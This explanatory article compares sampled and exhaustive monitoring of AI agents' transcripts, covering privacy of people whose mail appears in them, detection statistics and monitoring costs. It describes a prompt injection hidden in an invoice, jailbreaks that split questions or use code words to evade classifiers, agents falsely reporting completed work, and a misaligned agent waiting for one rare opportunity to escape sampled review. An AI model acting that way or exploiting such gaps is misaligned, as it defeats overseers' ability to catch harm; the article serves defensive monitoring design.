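# Sampled and Exhaustive Monitoring of AI Agents, and What Each Means for Privacy

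## What is recorded when an AI agent works, and who reads it?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, picks each step, and ordinary software carries it out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do office paperwork. The work leaves a long written record, and whoever runs the agents can monitor them by checking this record for errors, misuse or sabotage, either during the work or afterwards. In sampled monitoring, somebody reviews a part of the records, chosen at random or by risk. In exhaustive monitoring, a machine reads every record, which human reviewers could never do but a language model in principle can. Those records include a good deal that people wrote for somebody else to read.

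### One late invoice

In an invented example, a clerk at a furniture maker tells an office agent that the varnish supplier's invoice is six weeks overdue and instructs it to find out why and settle it. The model requests a search of the clerk's mailbox for the supplier's name. Software runs the search and adds the eleven messages it finds to the model's input. The model writes a few lines of reasoning (the supplier seems to have billed one delivery twice), then requests the contract and receives all thirty pages. It drafts a reply offering to pay the undisputed part. The clerk approves the reply, and the agent enters the payment in the ledger.

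The mailbox, the contract store and the ledger are the agent's tools, and each request to one of them is a tool call. The whole run, from the instruction to the ledger entry, is a session. The full record of a session is its transcript, also called a trace or a trajectory. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a transcript includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides each step into the model's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action taken, and what the environment returned. There is no agreed format yet. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a working draft circulated through the IETF, which sets many internet standards, proposes one that covers messages, tool calls, reasoning and system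 events.

An AI agent's work can be recorded in more detail than a human clerk's. A clerk might leave a sent email and a ledger entry, but nobody could reconstruct which other messages he glanced at along the way. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can build agents that automatically produce detailed records of their own activity. Much of the extra detail's value for oversight comes from the fact that, as Huo and colleagues argue, many failures show up only in the trajectory, the sequence of steps the agent took. If an agent looked through a folder of salary letters before writing a polite reply, nothing in the reply would show it.

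Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records the agent's work, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the session ends. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, so anyone checking whether the furniture maker's ledger is right has to look at the ledger itself.

### Whose words are in it

Several people have contributed to the transcript by now, most of them without knowing it. The clerk wrote the instruction, and someone in the IT department wrote the standing instructions that the agent gets at the start of every session. In one of the eleven emails, the warehouse manager explains that he signed for the delivery late because he was at the hospital with his son. In another, the clerk's boss is rude about the supplier.

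The record also includes people outside the company. The supplier's bookkeeper apologises for the double billing and says that her colleague is on sick leave. She was writing to a customer's accounts department, has never dealt with the agent, and has no way of knowing that an agent opened her message. Her colleague wrote nothing, but his name and a fact about his health are recorded. Two directors who signed the contract years ago also appear in the record.

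Outsiders' words are often the part of a transcript that matters most for security, so a company can't easily remove them before anyone checks it. Microsoft (2026), in a blog post on protecting agents while they run, describes a finance agent, much like the one above, that processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice but contains hidden instructions to search the company's internal documents for sensitive material and email the results to him. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Anyone checking for it has to read incoming mail from strangers, including the bookkeeper's apology, because the attack and the apology arrive the same way.

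### Three acts under one name

"Monitoring" can mean recording a session, having a machine read the record, or having a person read it. Each has its own coverage, the share of sessions it reaches. Suppose the furniture maker's agents run 1,000 sessions in a week, and the company records 900, has a model read 300 and an auditor read 3. Its coverage is 90% for recording, 30% for machine reading and 0.3% for human reading, and the company could truthfully say it monitors any of those percentages of its sessions.

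The machine reader is the monitor, a model or program that reads transcripts and scores them for signs of trouble. When a session scores badly enough, the monitor raises a flag, a report that the session needs attention. Developers already do something similar when they test agents. OpenAI's manual page *Trace grading* describes assigning scores or labels to an agent's trace. A monitor can be as simple as a few lines of code that check whether the sum in the ledger matches the sum on the invoice, but judging whether the agent had a legitimate reason to open the salary folder takes a language model or a person. Anthropic's comparison of the three kinds of grader, written for testing but also relevant here, rates code as fast, cheap and brittle, models as flexible but in need of calibration against human judgment, and people as the gold standard but slow and expensive. It lists spot-check sampling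 among the methods for human graders.

Real products pull the three acts apart in all sorts of ways.

- **Everything filtered, some of it reviewed, little of it open to people.** Microsoft's privacy terms for the models it sells through its Foundry cloud service provide for a filter that evaluates every prompt and response as it passes. Only after signs of abuse may the service select a sample for closer review, by default with AI models. Human reviewers can see only material that the system has already flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern.
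- **Recorded, but closed to human readers.** OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days for customers who reach its models through its programming interface. Under one of its special arrangements it stores the content in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under another, it runs automated safety checks for customers whose content it has promised not to retain.
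- **Recorded, but unread by anyone.** According to Microsoft's *Configure and verify compliance governance*, data on an agent's interactions sits in the audit log, yet a search for legal evidence will not find it unless somebody names that agent as a source.

Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains how a company can export a log of what its office agent, Cowork, does. In current versions of the desktop app, the log leaves out the text of prompts, responses and tool inputs unless an administrator turns them on. It records metadata: which tool the agent used, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and whether the user approved the action. In the late invoice example, an auditor would see that the agent searched a mailbox and wrote to a ledger, but nothing about varnish or sick leave. This protects the bookkeeper's privacy much better, but makes the log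 much less useful against a prompt injection. The log still contains some personal details, since it includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders whatever the setting, and an error message can repeat part of the request that caused it.

A log can also miss entire sessions. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a service that gives business customers full transcripts, but the trial version leaves out sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Exhaustive monitoring means that a machine reads every recorded session, so if a company records 90% of its sessions, exhaustive monitoring covers only that 90%.

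### Before the payment or after it

A monitor can read the transcript after the session ends, or it can approve each action before the agent takes it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treats activity logs and real-time monitoring as separate measures, each of which can be more or less intrusive depending on its design.

Microsoft's invoice scenario is an example of monitoring that can block an action. Before the agent can search the company's documents, the platform sends a request to a security product, Microsoft Defender. The request contains the planned action, the search terms, the outputs of earlier steps and context from the email that started the task. Defender blocks the search, and the security team gets an alert. Microsoft wrote the scenario about its own product and gives no figures on how often the check succeeds, so the scenario is evidence of how the check works but not of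 how reliable it is.

When Microsoft opened the feature to outside monitoring systems in September 2025, it gave them one second to respond. If no answer arrives in time, the agent treats the action as approved. A company could therefore submit every planned action for checking and still have some go through unchecked because the monitor responded too slowly. The blocking monitor also sees no less of people's correspondence, because it receives the user's prompt, the chat history and the inputs to the tool, and customers cannot trim that list.

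Reviewers who work after the fact have the complete transcript and no need to hurry, which helps when no single step looks wrong but the sequence does. By then, though, the furniture maker's money may already be in the wrong account. Later review and live monitoring mostly complement each other, and a coverage figure means little unless readers know which of them it describes.

### Three settings

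Who monitors an agent matters as much as how they do it. The simplest case is an AI developer monitoring the agents it uses internally, because it owns the model and the computers and employs most of the people whose words appear in the records. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (October 19, 2026 version) sets a goal of moving toward an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027, in which the company would keep centralised records of all critical AI development work and use AI to analyse them for, among other things, concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The plan therefore explicitly includes monitoring the staff who work alongside the agents.

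A provider that monitors its customers' use is further removed from the work. If the furniture maker rents its model from a provider, the eleven emails and the contract pass through the provider's servers. But the provider has no dealings with the warehouse manager or the bookkeeper, and it cannot check the ledger to see what happened. It is mostly interested in misuse, such as customers using the model for fraud or break-ins. Providers partly make up for this distance by restricting access to the data. At Microsoft, for instance, human reviewers of Foundry data retrieve individual requests by their ID, and team managers must approve the access.

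An employer that monitors the agents its staff use knows who everyone involved is. Anthropic's service ties each transcript to a verified user ID and email address. Microsoft's compliance suite, Purview, audits agents' interactions with people, tools and other agents, and administrators audit an agent much as they would a member of staff. Purview can also scan communications between agents and people for harassment or the sharing of sensitive information, with usernames replaced by pseudonyms. A transcript collected to check whether an agent misbehaved can therefore be used equally well to check whether an employee did, and it also records unrelated remarks, such as a manager's rude comment about a supplier.

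These settings overlap. The provider and the employer may each monitor the invoice session, with different coverage, retention periods and criteria for what counts as a problem. A reader told only that "the session was monitored" can't tell who monitored it.

### The assistant and the monitor

When people say that AI agents are reading their mail, they may mean either of two things. The assistant agent reads the clerk's mail because the clerk told it to, and reports back to the clerk. The monitor reads the assistant's transcript, which now contains copies of the same eleven emails, and reports to the employer's security team or the provider. The clerk may not know that the monitor is reading them too. The bookkeeper asked for neither reading, and whether the law requires her consent to either is a separate question.

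The monitor has access only to the parts of the mailbox that the assistant opened. This is a real limit for an agent that fetches eleven messages about varnish, but hardly one for the always-on personal agents that several companies launched in 2026, which connect to a person's email, calendar, messaging and payment accounts and check them throughout the day. Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's briefing on legal evidence, notes that when such an agent sends a work email and a private one, each goes into its own account, but the records of both are mixed together in "a third place". A morning briefing, for example, may rank a client's deadline next to a child's doctor's appointment. Each approval also leaves a record of what the agent told the user, what the user authorised, and when.

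The firm worries that transcripts will reach readers nobody planned for. It notes that in May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that the company would otherwise have deleted. Once a transcript exists, a court or an opposing party may read it long after the monitor has finished.

### A company to calculate with

This comparison of sampling and full reading uses an invented company whose agents complete 1,000,000 sessions a day. Each transcript is 200,000 tokens long. A token is the unit of text that language models process, either a short word or part of a longer one. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word, so each transcript is about 150,000 words, the length of a long novel. The late invoice would need less, but this length is plausible for demanding work, since Huo and colleagues put long tasks at more than 100,000 tokens, most of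 them irrelevant to any given failure. Ten of the million daily sessions are seriously harmful. For example, an agent pays a fraudster or sends customer records to a stranger. The figure of 10 is an assumption, chosen to represent harm that is rare but happens every day.

One session in 100,000 is therefore harmful, and a reviewer who opened a thousand at random would most likely find no harmful ones. Reading every session would mean reading 200 billion tokens a day. At 250 words a minute, a person would need ten hours to read one transcript, so the company would need about 1.25 million people reading eight hours a day. A model can read the transcripts instead, at a price that depends on which model is used.

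## How much does a sample catch?

Having a model read one session in a hundred instead of all of them cuts the cost by 99%, whatever the price per transcript. For a small operation, the saving hardly matters. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a company agent that traces the causes of cloud outages in a few hundred sessions a day. Small models on the company's own machines can evaluate every session within a routine budget, but nobody has labelled the sessions, so the accuracy of the evaluations is still unmeasured. The case for sampling is much stronger at a million sessions a day, and how useful a sample is depends on what the company wants from it.

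The company might want to know how often something goes wrong, or it might want to catch each case. The US tax service, the IRS, uses separate audits for these two aims. It audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, which it put at $441 billion, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It also audits returns that look suspicious, to collect the unpaid tax. The random audits are enough for a decent estimate but could never recover much of the $441 billion.

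### The chance of seeing at least one

Suppose reviewers read a share q of all sessions, picked at random, and k sessions are harmful. Each harmful session escapes them with probability 1−q, and all k escape with probability (1−q)^k. The chance that they see at least one is therefore

1 − (1−q)^k

The invented company has ten harmful sessions among its million each day. If it reads a random 1% of sessions, its chance of seeing at least one harmful session on a given day is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Over 30 days, with 300 harmful sessions, the chance rises to about 95%.

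| Share of sessions read | Chance of seeing at least one harmful session in a day | The same over 30 days | Harmful sessions left unread in 30 days, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 26% | 299.7 of 300 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 95% | 297 of 300 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 270 of 300 |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 150 of 300 |

The 95% is the chance of finding at least one harmful session, and on average the reviewers will open only three of the 300. That may be enough if all 300 come from one faulty instruction, such as one that makes the agent pay duplicate invoices. Engineers need only one example to find the fault and stop the rest, and with a 1% sample they would wait about ten days for it. But if the 300 are unrelated, finding three does nothing about the other 297. Something that happens only once, such as an agent emailing the customer list to a stranger, has a 1% chance of being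 found.

Researchers use small random samples to learn what agents commonly get wrong. For *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that choose products for a user in environments with misaligned incentives, one researcher annotated 200 randomly drawn episodes and a second reviewed the annotations. A random sample of 200 sessions will almost certainly include a behavior that occurs in one session in 20, but has only a 0.2% chance of including one that occurs in one session in 100,000.

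At this scale, even a 1% sample is 10,000 novel-length transcripts a day, which would take about 12,500 full-time readers. A more realistic team of 100 would read 80 transcripts a day and come across a harmful session about once every three and a half years.

All these figures assume that readers recognise every harmful session they open. If they recognise only a share r of them, q in the formula becomes q times r. With r at 80% and coverage at 1%, the chance falls to 7.7% in a day and 91% in 30 days.

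### When the sample comes back clean

On most days the company's reviewers will find nothing. Surgeons had a similar problem in the 1990s, when some reported series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, for n above 30). This follows from the formula above, because an event with rate p does not occur in n cases with probability (1−p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

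A clean sample of 10,000 sessions is therefore still consistent with a rate as high as 0.03%, or 300 harmful sessions a day. The company has ten, but its manager can't tell from the sample whether the number is zero, ten or 300. To bring the upper limit down to ten a day, reviewers would have to read 300,000 sessions without finding a harmful one.

The same limit applies to tests before release. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that a released model handles more requests, and more varied ones, than it did in testing, so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur in use. It studies ways to make a model produce a rare behaviour much more often than it naturally would. Researchers can then correct for the increase and estimate the natural rate. These methods could find some problems that a random sample would take months to reach, but they only work if researchers can run the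 model repeatedly, and past activity in a real mailbox can't be rerun.

A reader who raises false alarms causes a different problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a daily sample. If the true rate is θ, the model recognises a share r of violations, and its false-positive rate is f, then the measured rate is

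rθ + f(1−θ)

For rare events, the second term dominates. With a true rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of all detections are false. Harm at the invented company is a hundred times rarer, at 0.001% of sessions. With the same false-positive rate, a sample of 10,000 sessions would produce about ten false detections and, on average, a tenth of a true one. An estimate that counted every detection as real would put harm at roughly 1,000 sessions a day.

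A standard correction subtracts f from the measured rate and divides the result by r − f. Pinterest applies it when the error becomes large enough to matter. But at one harmful session in 100,000, an error in f of a hundredth of a percentage point would shift the company's estimate by about 100 sessions a day, so it would do better to have a person check every detection in the sample.

### Harm spread over several sessions

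Sampling works worst when no single session looks wrong. Suppose an agent changes a supplier's bank details on Monday, raises a payment limit on Wednesday and pays an invoice on Friday. Each session looks routine, and a reviewer would need all three to recognize the theft. If reviewers sample each session independently with probability q, their chance of drawing all three is q³. That is one in a million at 1% coverage and 12.5% at 50%. Reviewers would have to read about 79% of all sessions to have an even chance of drawing all three.

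The same arithmetic applies when network engineers sample packets, the small units in which data travels. *Towards Informative Statistical Flow Inversion* (2007) works through it for flows, the series of packets that make up one connection. When a router samples half of all packets, it catches both packets of a two-packet flow 25% of the time, only one 50% of the time, and neither 25% of the time. For the three-session theft at 50% coverage, reviewers would see all three sessions 12.5% of the time, none of them 12.5% of the time, and one or two 75% of the time. They would usually see only part of the evidence and have no reason to think it was evidence.

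A company can get around this by sampling a larger unit than the session, such as a person. If it picks 1% of its staff at random and reads everything their agents did that month, the chance of catching the theft goes back up from one in a million to 1%. This only works if the records link each session to a person, and it fails when the thief spreads the steps over several accounts. It also changes who loses privacy, because a few people have all their sessions read instead of everyone having a few read.

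### Choosing what to read

Nearly all the sessions in a plain random sample are harmless. A company can improve on this with stratified sampling, which means dividing sessions into groups and drawing a set number from each, so that the sample includes small but important groups, such as agents that can make payments. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a test of the software that connects models to their tools, drew 80 runs for each combination of model and software, 20 from runs that earned full marks and 60 from runs that did not. It included at least two runs from each type of task where there were enough, and it recorded each run's probability of selection.

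That probability makes a lopsided sample usable for estimates. Suppose a score that takes little compute marks 10,000 of the invented company's daily sessions as risky, and six of the ten harmful ones are among them. The company can still read only 10,000 sessions a day, so it reads 5,000 of the risky ones and 5,000 of the other 990,000. It now catches an average of three harmful sessions a day instead of 0.1, and its chance of seeing at least one is over 98%.

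If it scaled up directly from its sample, though, it would conclude that about 300 sessions a day are harmful. To correct this, it counts each harmful session it finds as one divided by that session's probability of selection. A harmful session counts as two if it comes from the risky group, where reviewers read half the sessions, and as 198 if it comes from the other group, where they read one in 198. On average, this gives the correct total of ten, with six from the risky group and four from the other. The daily estimate would still vary widely. It would usually be around six, but about one day in fifty it would be more than 200.

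Pinterest's system works on the same principle but gives each item its own probability of being sampled. It adds a small constant to a risk score from another model, so that no item's chance is zero, and multiplies the result by the number of views the item received. Dobi and colleagues report that, for the same number of labels, weighting by risk and views put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as weighting by views alone. In their simulation, moderate weighting narrowed the uncertainty of the estimate by about 46%, but very steep weighting made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did, because a sampled violation with a low score then counts for very many others.

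In another test with worse risk scores, the estimate stayed correct on average but became less precise. A bad score is a bigger problem for a company that wants to catch harmful sessions, because reviewers probably won't open the ones it ranks low.

The simplest form of risk weighting is to read every session that failed or looked unusual, such as when a tool returned an error, the user cancelled, or the agent took ten times as many steps as normal. Disagreement between models can also be a warning sign. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system in which two agents extract data from reports of clinical trials and people review the doubtful entries. The review queue held 15.6% of the entries and 40% of the errors. Correcting those errors raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of entries at random would have raised it to 93.0%. But the other 60% of the errors were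 outside the queue. Risk weighting can similarly miss an agent session that runs smoothly but sends money to a fraudster, since a successful fraud causes no error message.

A company that reads only the transcripts its risk score selects also can't reliably estimate how much harm there is. When Henderson and colleagues simulated audit policies on past tax data, always choosing the returns with the highest predicted adjustment found plenty of unpaid tax but gave a badly biased estimate of the total. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. Their own method, which selects returns at random but gives risky ones a higher chance, found a comparable amount of money and kept the estimate unbiased, though with more variance. The IRS also uses data from its random audits to train its risk score. But Henderson and colleagues note that random audits burden people who did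 nothing wrong. Randomly reviewing an agent's transcripts has the same drawback, because it means reading innocent people's private correspondence.

### Random audits as a deterrent

Tax audits also influence people who are never audited, and a company might hope its sampling does the same. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models applicants who can either earn a qualification or fake it. An audit that catches one kind of faking with probability p and imposes a penalty Δ adds an expected penalty of p times Δ to that kind of faking. In one of the paper's examples, audits with a 40% chance of detection raise the total burden of the two ways of cheating to 1.1 and 1.0, compared with 0.6 for honest work, so the applicant does the work.

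Deterrence depends on the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, so a rare audit can deter as well as a frequent one if the penalty is large enough. At 1% coverage, the penalty has to exceed 100 times the gain. Losing a job may well be that bad for an employee who uses an agent to falsify an expense claim, but losing a throwaway account is a negligible penalty for a fraudster abroad.

Whether deterrence could work on the agent itself depends on why the agent does harm. An agent that misreads a contract or obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice isn't weighing the risk of an audit. Deterrence could matter only for an agent that pursues an aim its operator would object to, expects that someone might read the session, and has something to lose. The penalty for such an agent could be very large, because copies of one model may run all million sessions, and a single discovery could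 lead the developer to retrain or withdraw every copy. A model that misbehaved ten times a day would face the 95% chance of discovery within a month, but one that waited for a single valuable opportunity would face only a 1% chance.

People also have to believe that the audits happen. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that, after a long time without an audit, begins to suspect that the inspector is unable to audit and becomes more tempted to break the rules. Even an audit that finds nothing can counter that suspicion, because it shows that the inspector is still able to audit. A company that wants its sampling to deter staff should therefore tell them about reviews, including those that find nothing. An agent without memory between sessions can't notice a long gap between audits, so its expectations would have to come from its training or instructions. Both papers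 are theoretical and concern people or firms, so applying them to AI agents is guesswork for now.

### What older fields chose

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, present network security as a model for monitoring agents. They write that the industry had to turn to sampling, for example by logging one packet in 1,000, and to concentrate its monitoring where the risk was. Sampling did become normal practice, and by 2009 it had a proposed internet standard, *Sampling and Filtering Techniques for IP Packet Selection* by Zseby, Molina and colleagues. But network operators originally sampled traffic to plan capacity, which only requires estimates. When they later used the same samples to look for attacks, the results were much poorer.

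*Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* (Mai, Chuah and colleagues, 2006) measured how much sampling reduces the detection of port scans, in which someone tries many addresses or entry points to find a way in. On traffic recorded from a large internet provider, one detector found 79.6% of the known scanners when it had every packet and 45.6% when it had one packet in 500.

Light sampling caused a different problem. False alarms tripled when one packet in ten was sampled, because the detector treated a connection with only an opening packet as a failed attempt, and sampling had cut many ordinary connections down to one packet. *Revisiting the Issues On Netflow Sample and Export Performance* (2007) found the same distortion: more than 90% of the flows in a sampled stream were single packets. Reviewers of agents would have a similar problem if they sampled individual steps instead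 of whole sessions, because a payment can look like theft when the step containing the clerk's approval is missing from the sample.

In tests by Mai and colleagues, randomly keeping or dropping whole flows worked best. Even at the setting equivalent to one in 500, detection fell by only about 15%, although the method needs a lot of memory and processing power. Two methods that favour large flows did worse than plain packet sampling, because scanners send small flows. Risk weighting in general can have this problem. A company that mostly reads its longest or most expensive sessions could catch less harm than it would with a random sample if the harm is in short, cheap ones.

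*Characterizing and Improving Distributed Intrusion Detection Systems* (2007), from Sandia National Laboratories, tested Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, and found that its performance dropped considerably even when it received one packet in five. The percentages from these studies don't apply to agents, because a packet contains very little information, while a single transcript can be enough to prove harm. But the studies do show that a sampling scheme can work well for planners and still be a poor way to find attackers.

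Pinterest is a more recent case, and closer to the choice that companies with agents now face. When it relied on human reviewers, it could produce estimates only monthly or quarterly. Language models then cut the cost of labelling by about 95%. Pinterest still samples for these estimates rather than labelling everything, but it now does so every day, typically taking 10,000 to 100,000 items for each policy. It uses the labels only for measurement, never to take action against a user. Other models handle enforcement.

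### A sample of training data

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of checking a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). Post-training data and rewards are the examples and scores that shape a model's behaviour after its initial training. The check was meant to find egregious inconsistencies of a kind that Claude could detect.

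In October Anthropic reported that the check had found nothing that its existing reviews were not catching, and that it no longer ran the check routinely. A recent re-run on a sample of training data also flagged nothing. The company has retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals are most effective.

This review covered training data, not agents' activity, so it isn't evidence of how often agents do harm. It does show how a company may decide that a sample isn't worth the effort. Dropping a check that duplicates others is reasonable if the aim is to find common faults, but it is less reassuring about rare ones. Anthropic's update doesn't give the size of the sample, so outsiders can't work out how rare a fault would have to be to be missed. If the sample had held 10,000 examples, for instance, a fault in one of every 5,000 would still have had a 14% chance of not appearing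 in it.

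## What does it cost to have a model read everything?

The invented company's agents produce 200 billion tokens of transcripts a day. Reading all of that sounds unaffordable, but the company already pays a model to take in or write every one of those tokens. The useful figure is therefore the monitor's cost as a share of the agent's:

(tokens the monitor reads × its input price + tokens it writes × its output price) ÷ cost of the agent's session

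Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. This helps keep monitoring costs down, because monitors read a lot and write little. A verdict with a short explanation takes a few hundred tokens, however long the transcript is.

### The monitor's share of the bill

Suppose the agent's model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. In each session, the agent reads 150,000 tokens of instructions, emails and contracts for $0.60 and writes 50,000 tokens for $1.00, so the session costs $1.60. The company picks a monitor at half those prices. The monitor reads all 200,000 tokens for $0.40 and writes 500 for $0.005, so monitoring costs $0.405, or about 25% of the cost of the session. The prices are made up, but with these token counts the share depends only on the ratios between the prices.

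A cascade, in which a cheap monitor reads everything and passes suspicious sessions to a costlier one, brings this down a lot. If the cheap monitor costs c₁ per session, the costly one c₂, and the cheap one passes on a share p, the average cost is

c₁ + p × c₂

If the first filter costs $0.10 per million tokens (another assumption), c₁ is $0.02. If the filter sends 5% of sessions to the costly monitor, that adds 5% of $0.405, or about $0.02. The total is about $0.04, or 2.5% of the agent's bill.

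| | Cost per day at a million sessions | Share of the agents' bill | Harmful sessions recognised per day, out of 10 | Cost per harmful session recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents themselves | $1,600,000 | 100% | – | – |
| Random 1% sample | $4,050 | 0.25% | 0.08 | about $50,600 |
| Cascade | $40,250 | 2.5% | 7.2 | about $5,600 |
| Full reading by the costly monitor | $405,000 | 25% | 8 | about $50,600 |

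The last two columns assume that the cheap filter forwards 90% of harmful sessions and that the costly monitor detects 80% of the harmful sessions it reads.

Random sampling lowers the total cost but not the cost per find, because a 1% sample costs a hundredth as much as full reading and finds a hundredth as much. The cascade lowers the cost per find because its filter removes most of the harmless sessions before they reach the expensive monitor. Whether even $5,600 is worth paying depends on the harm. It would be a good price for catching a leaked customer list, but far too much for catching a $300 invoice that the agent paid twice.

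A person needs ten hours to read one transcript, which at $20 an hour would cost $200, about 500 times the monitor's price.

### What the example leaves out

This estimate of the agent's bill is probably too low, because it counts each token once. At every step, software sends the model the whole session so far, so the bill includes the same emails many times. Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing text the model has already processed and charging less to reuse it. If the session has 50 steps of 4,000 tokens each and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, re-reading adds about $2 to the agent's bill, and the monitor's share falls from 25% to about 11%.

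A monitor that approves each action in advance also has to re-read. Checking all 50 steps on the same terms costs about $1.63 per session, or 46% of the agent's new bill. Checking the payment before it leaves the account therefore costs about four times as much as reading the transcript afterwards. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) found in tests that cached re-reading made up 44% of the tokens its auditor used when it checked every action.

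Later reading may also save energy, because nobody is waiting for the results and the model can process many requests together. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a small model on an NVIDIA B300, a current data-centre chip. Serving sixteen users together instead of one cut the energy per token by about two thirds, but each user waited three times as long. They only measured the model writing tokens, and monitors mostly read, so the saving for a monitor could be different.

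The example also leaves out storage and engineering. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that if a bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call of its agents, retaining and processing the records would become impractical. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle for plain text. A 150,000-word transcript takes up about a megabyte, so the invented company would add a terabyte a day. At an assumed $0.03 per gigabyte per month, keeping 30 days of transcripts would cost about $900 a month, compared with $405,000 a day for reading them. Screenshots, copies of files and a search index for the text would take much more room.

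Srikumar and Nguyen's other points are stronger. The records of one bank agent may be split among several companies that don't share them, and most businesses haven't made the engineering investment that a cascade needs. People also have to check what the monitor flags, which may well cost more than the machine reading did. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to concentrate monitoring where the risk is and to log less detail. They think companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets.

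### Why cheaper tokens don't settle the matter

A general fall in model prices doesn't make full reading cheaper relative to the agent, because it cuts the agent's bill too. If every price in the example fell by 90%, the agent's session would cost $0.16 and the monitor $0.04, which is still 25% of the agent's cost.

The total would fall to $40,500 a day only if the company kept running the same number of sessions, and companies tend to give cheaper agents more work. With ten times as many sessions, the company would again pay $405,000 a day for monitoring. Sessions may also get longer, since a developer can use cheap tokens to let an agent reason for longer or try more approaches. The price of a finished task then falls more slowly than the price of a token, and the monitor has to read the extra tokens.

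Monitoring could get cheaper relative to the agent, because a company that always moves its agents to the best available model keeps paying for the newest models, while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time. If spotting a fraudulent payment takes a fixed level of ability, the monitor can stay at that level. If its price halved every year while the agent's bill stayed the same, the cost of monitoring would fall from 25% of the agent's bill to about 3% in three years. But if harm becomes harder to recognise as agents become more capable, the monitor has to improve too, and the saving disappears.

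In *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four models labeled 100 transcripts of agent systems answering test questions. The models had to identify which of nine kinds of failure each transcript contained, such as needless repetition or forgotten information. Compared with human labels, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 96.2% accurate and cost $0.17 for the whole set. GPT-5.4 was 96.4% accurate and cost $4.89, or 29 times as much. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, was 94.9% accurate and cost $0.31.

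So for this job a company would gain almost nothing by paying more. But these are ordinary failures on school-style questions, and nobody was trying to hide them. Accuracy also makes a monitor look better than it is when most labels are negative. Yue and colleagues' baseline was a random monitor that marks each failure as present 11% of the time. If failures occur roughly that often, a monitor that never reported any would still be about 89% accurate.

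Attackers make monitoring harder. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) compared classifiers of five sizes, all trained to catch attempts to get weapons information out of a model, and found that the larger ones consistently caught more. A cheap monitor might therefore be enough for a company worried about careless agents, but a company worried about determined attackers probably has to keep upgrading.

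New hardware could also widen the price gap between small and large models. Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose a chip built around a single small-model design, and estimate that it would use 690 times less energy per token than a B300 serving the same twelve users. They intend it partly for models that screen prompts and replies for safety. But nobody has manufactured the chip, and the estimate is the designers' own. It also applies to texts of about 16,000 tokens, so a 200,000-token transcript would have to be split up.

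### From 23.7% to about 1%

Engineering has so far improved the share more than waiting for lower prices would. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a fast first layer discarded most of the picture and passed the doubtful parts to slower layers.

The best-documented example for language models is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. They guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give information it would normally refuse to give, in this case about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They are called constitutional because Anthropic generates their training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first version, one classifier read the user's messages and another read the model's answers. Sharma and colleagues estimated that this added 23.7%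 to computing costs, based on estimated token costs for a random sample of real queries.

Attackers found ways around it. They split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or had the model answer in code words that a classifier couldn't interpret from the answer alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce that.

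| System | Computing cost, with the earlier two-classifier system at 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe as its first stage | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

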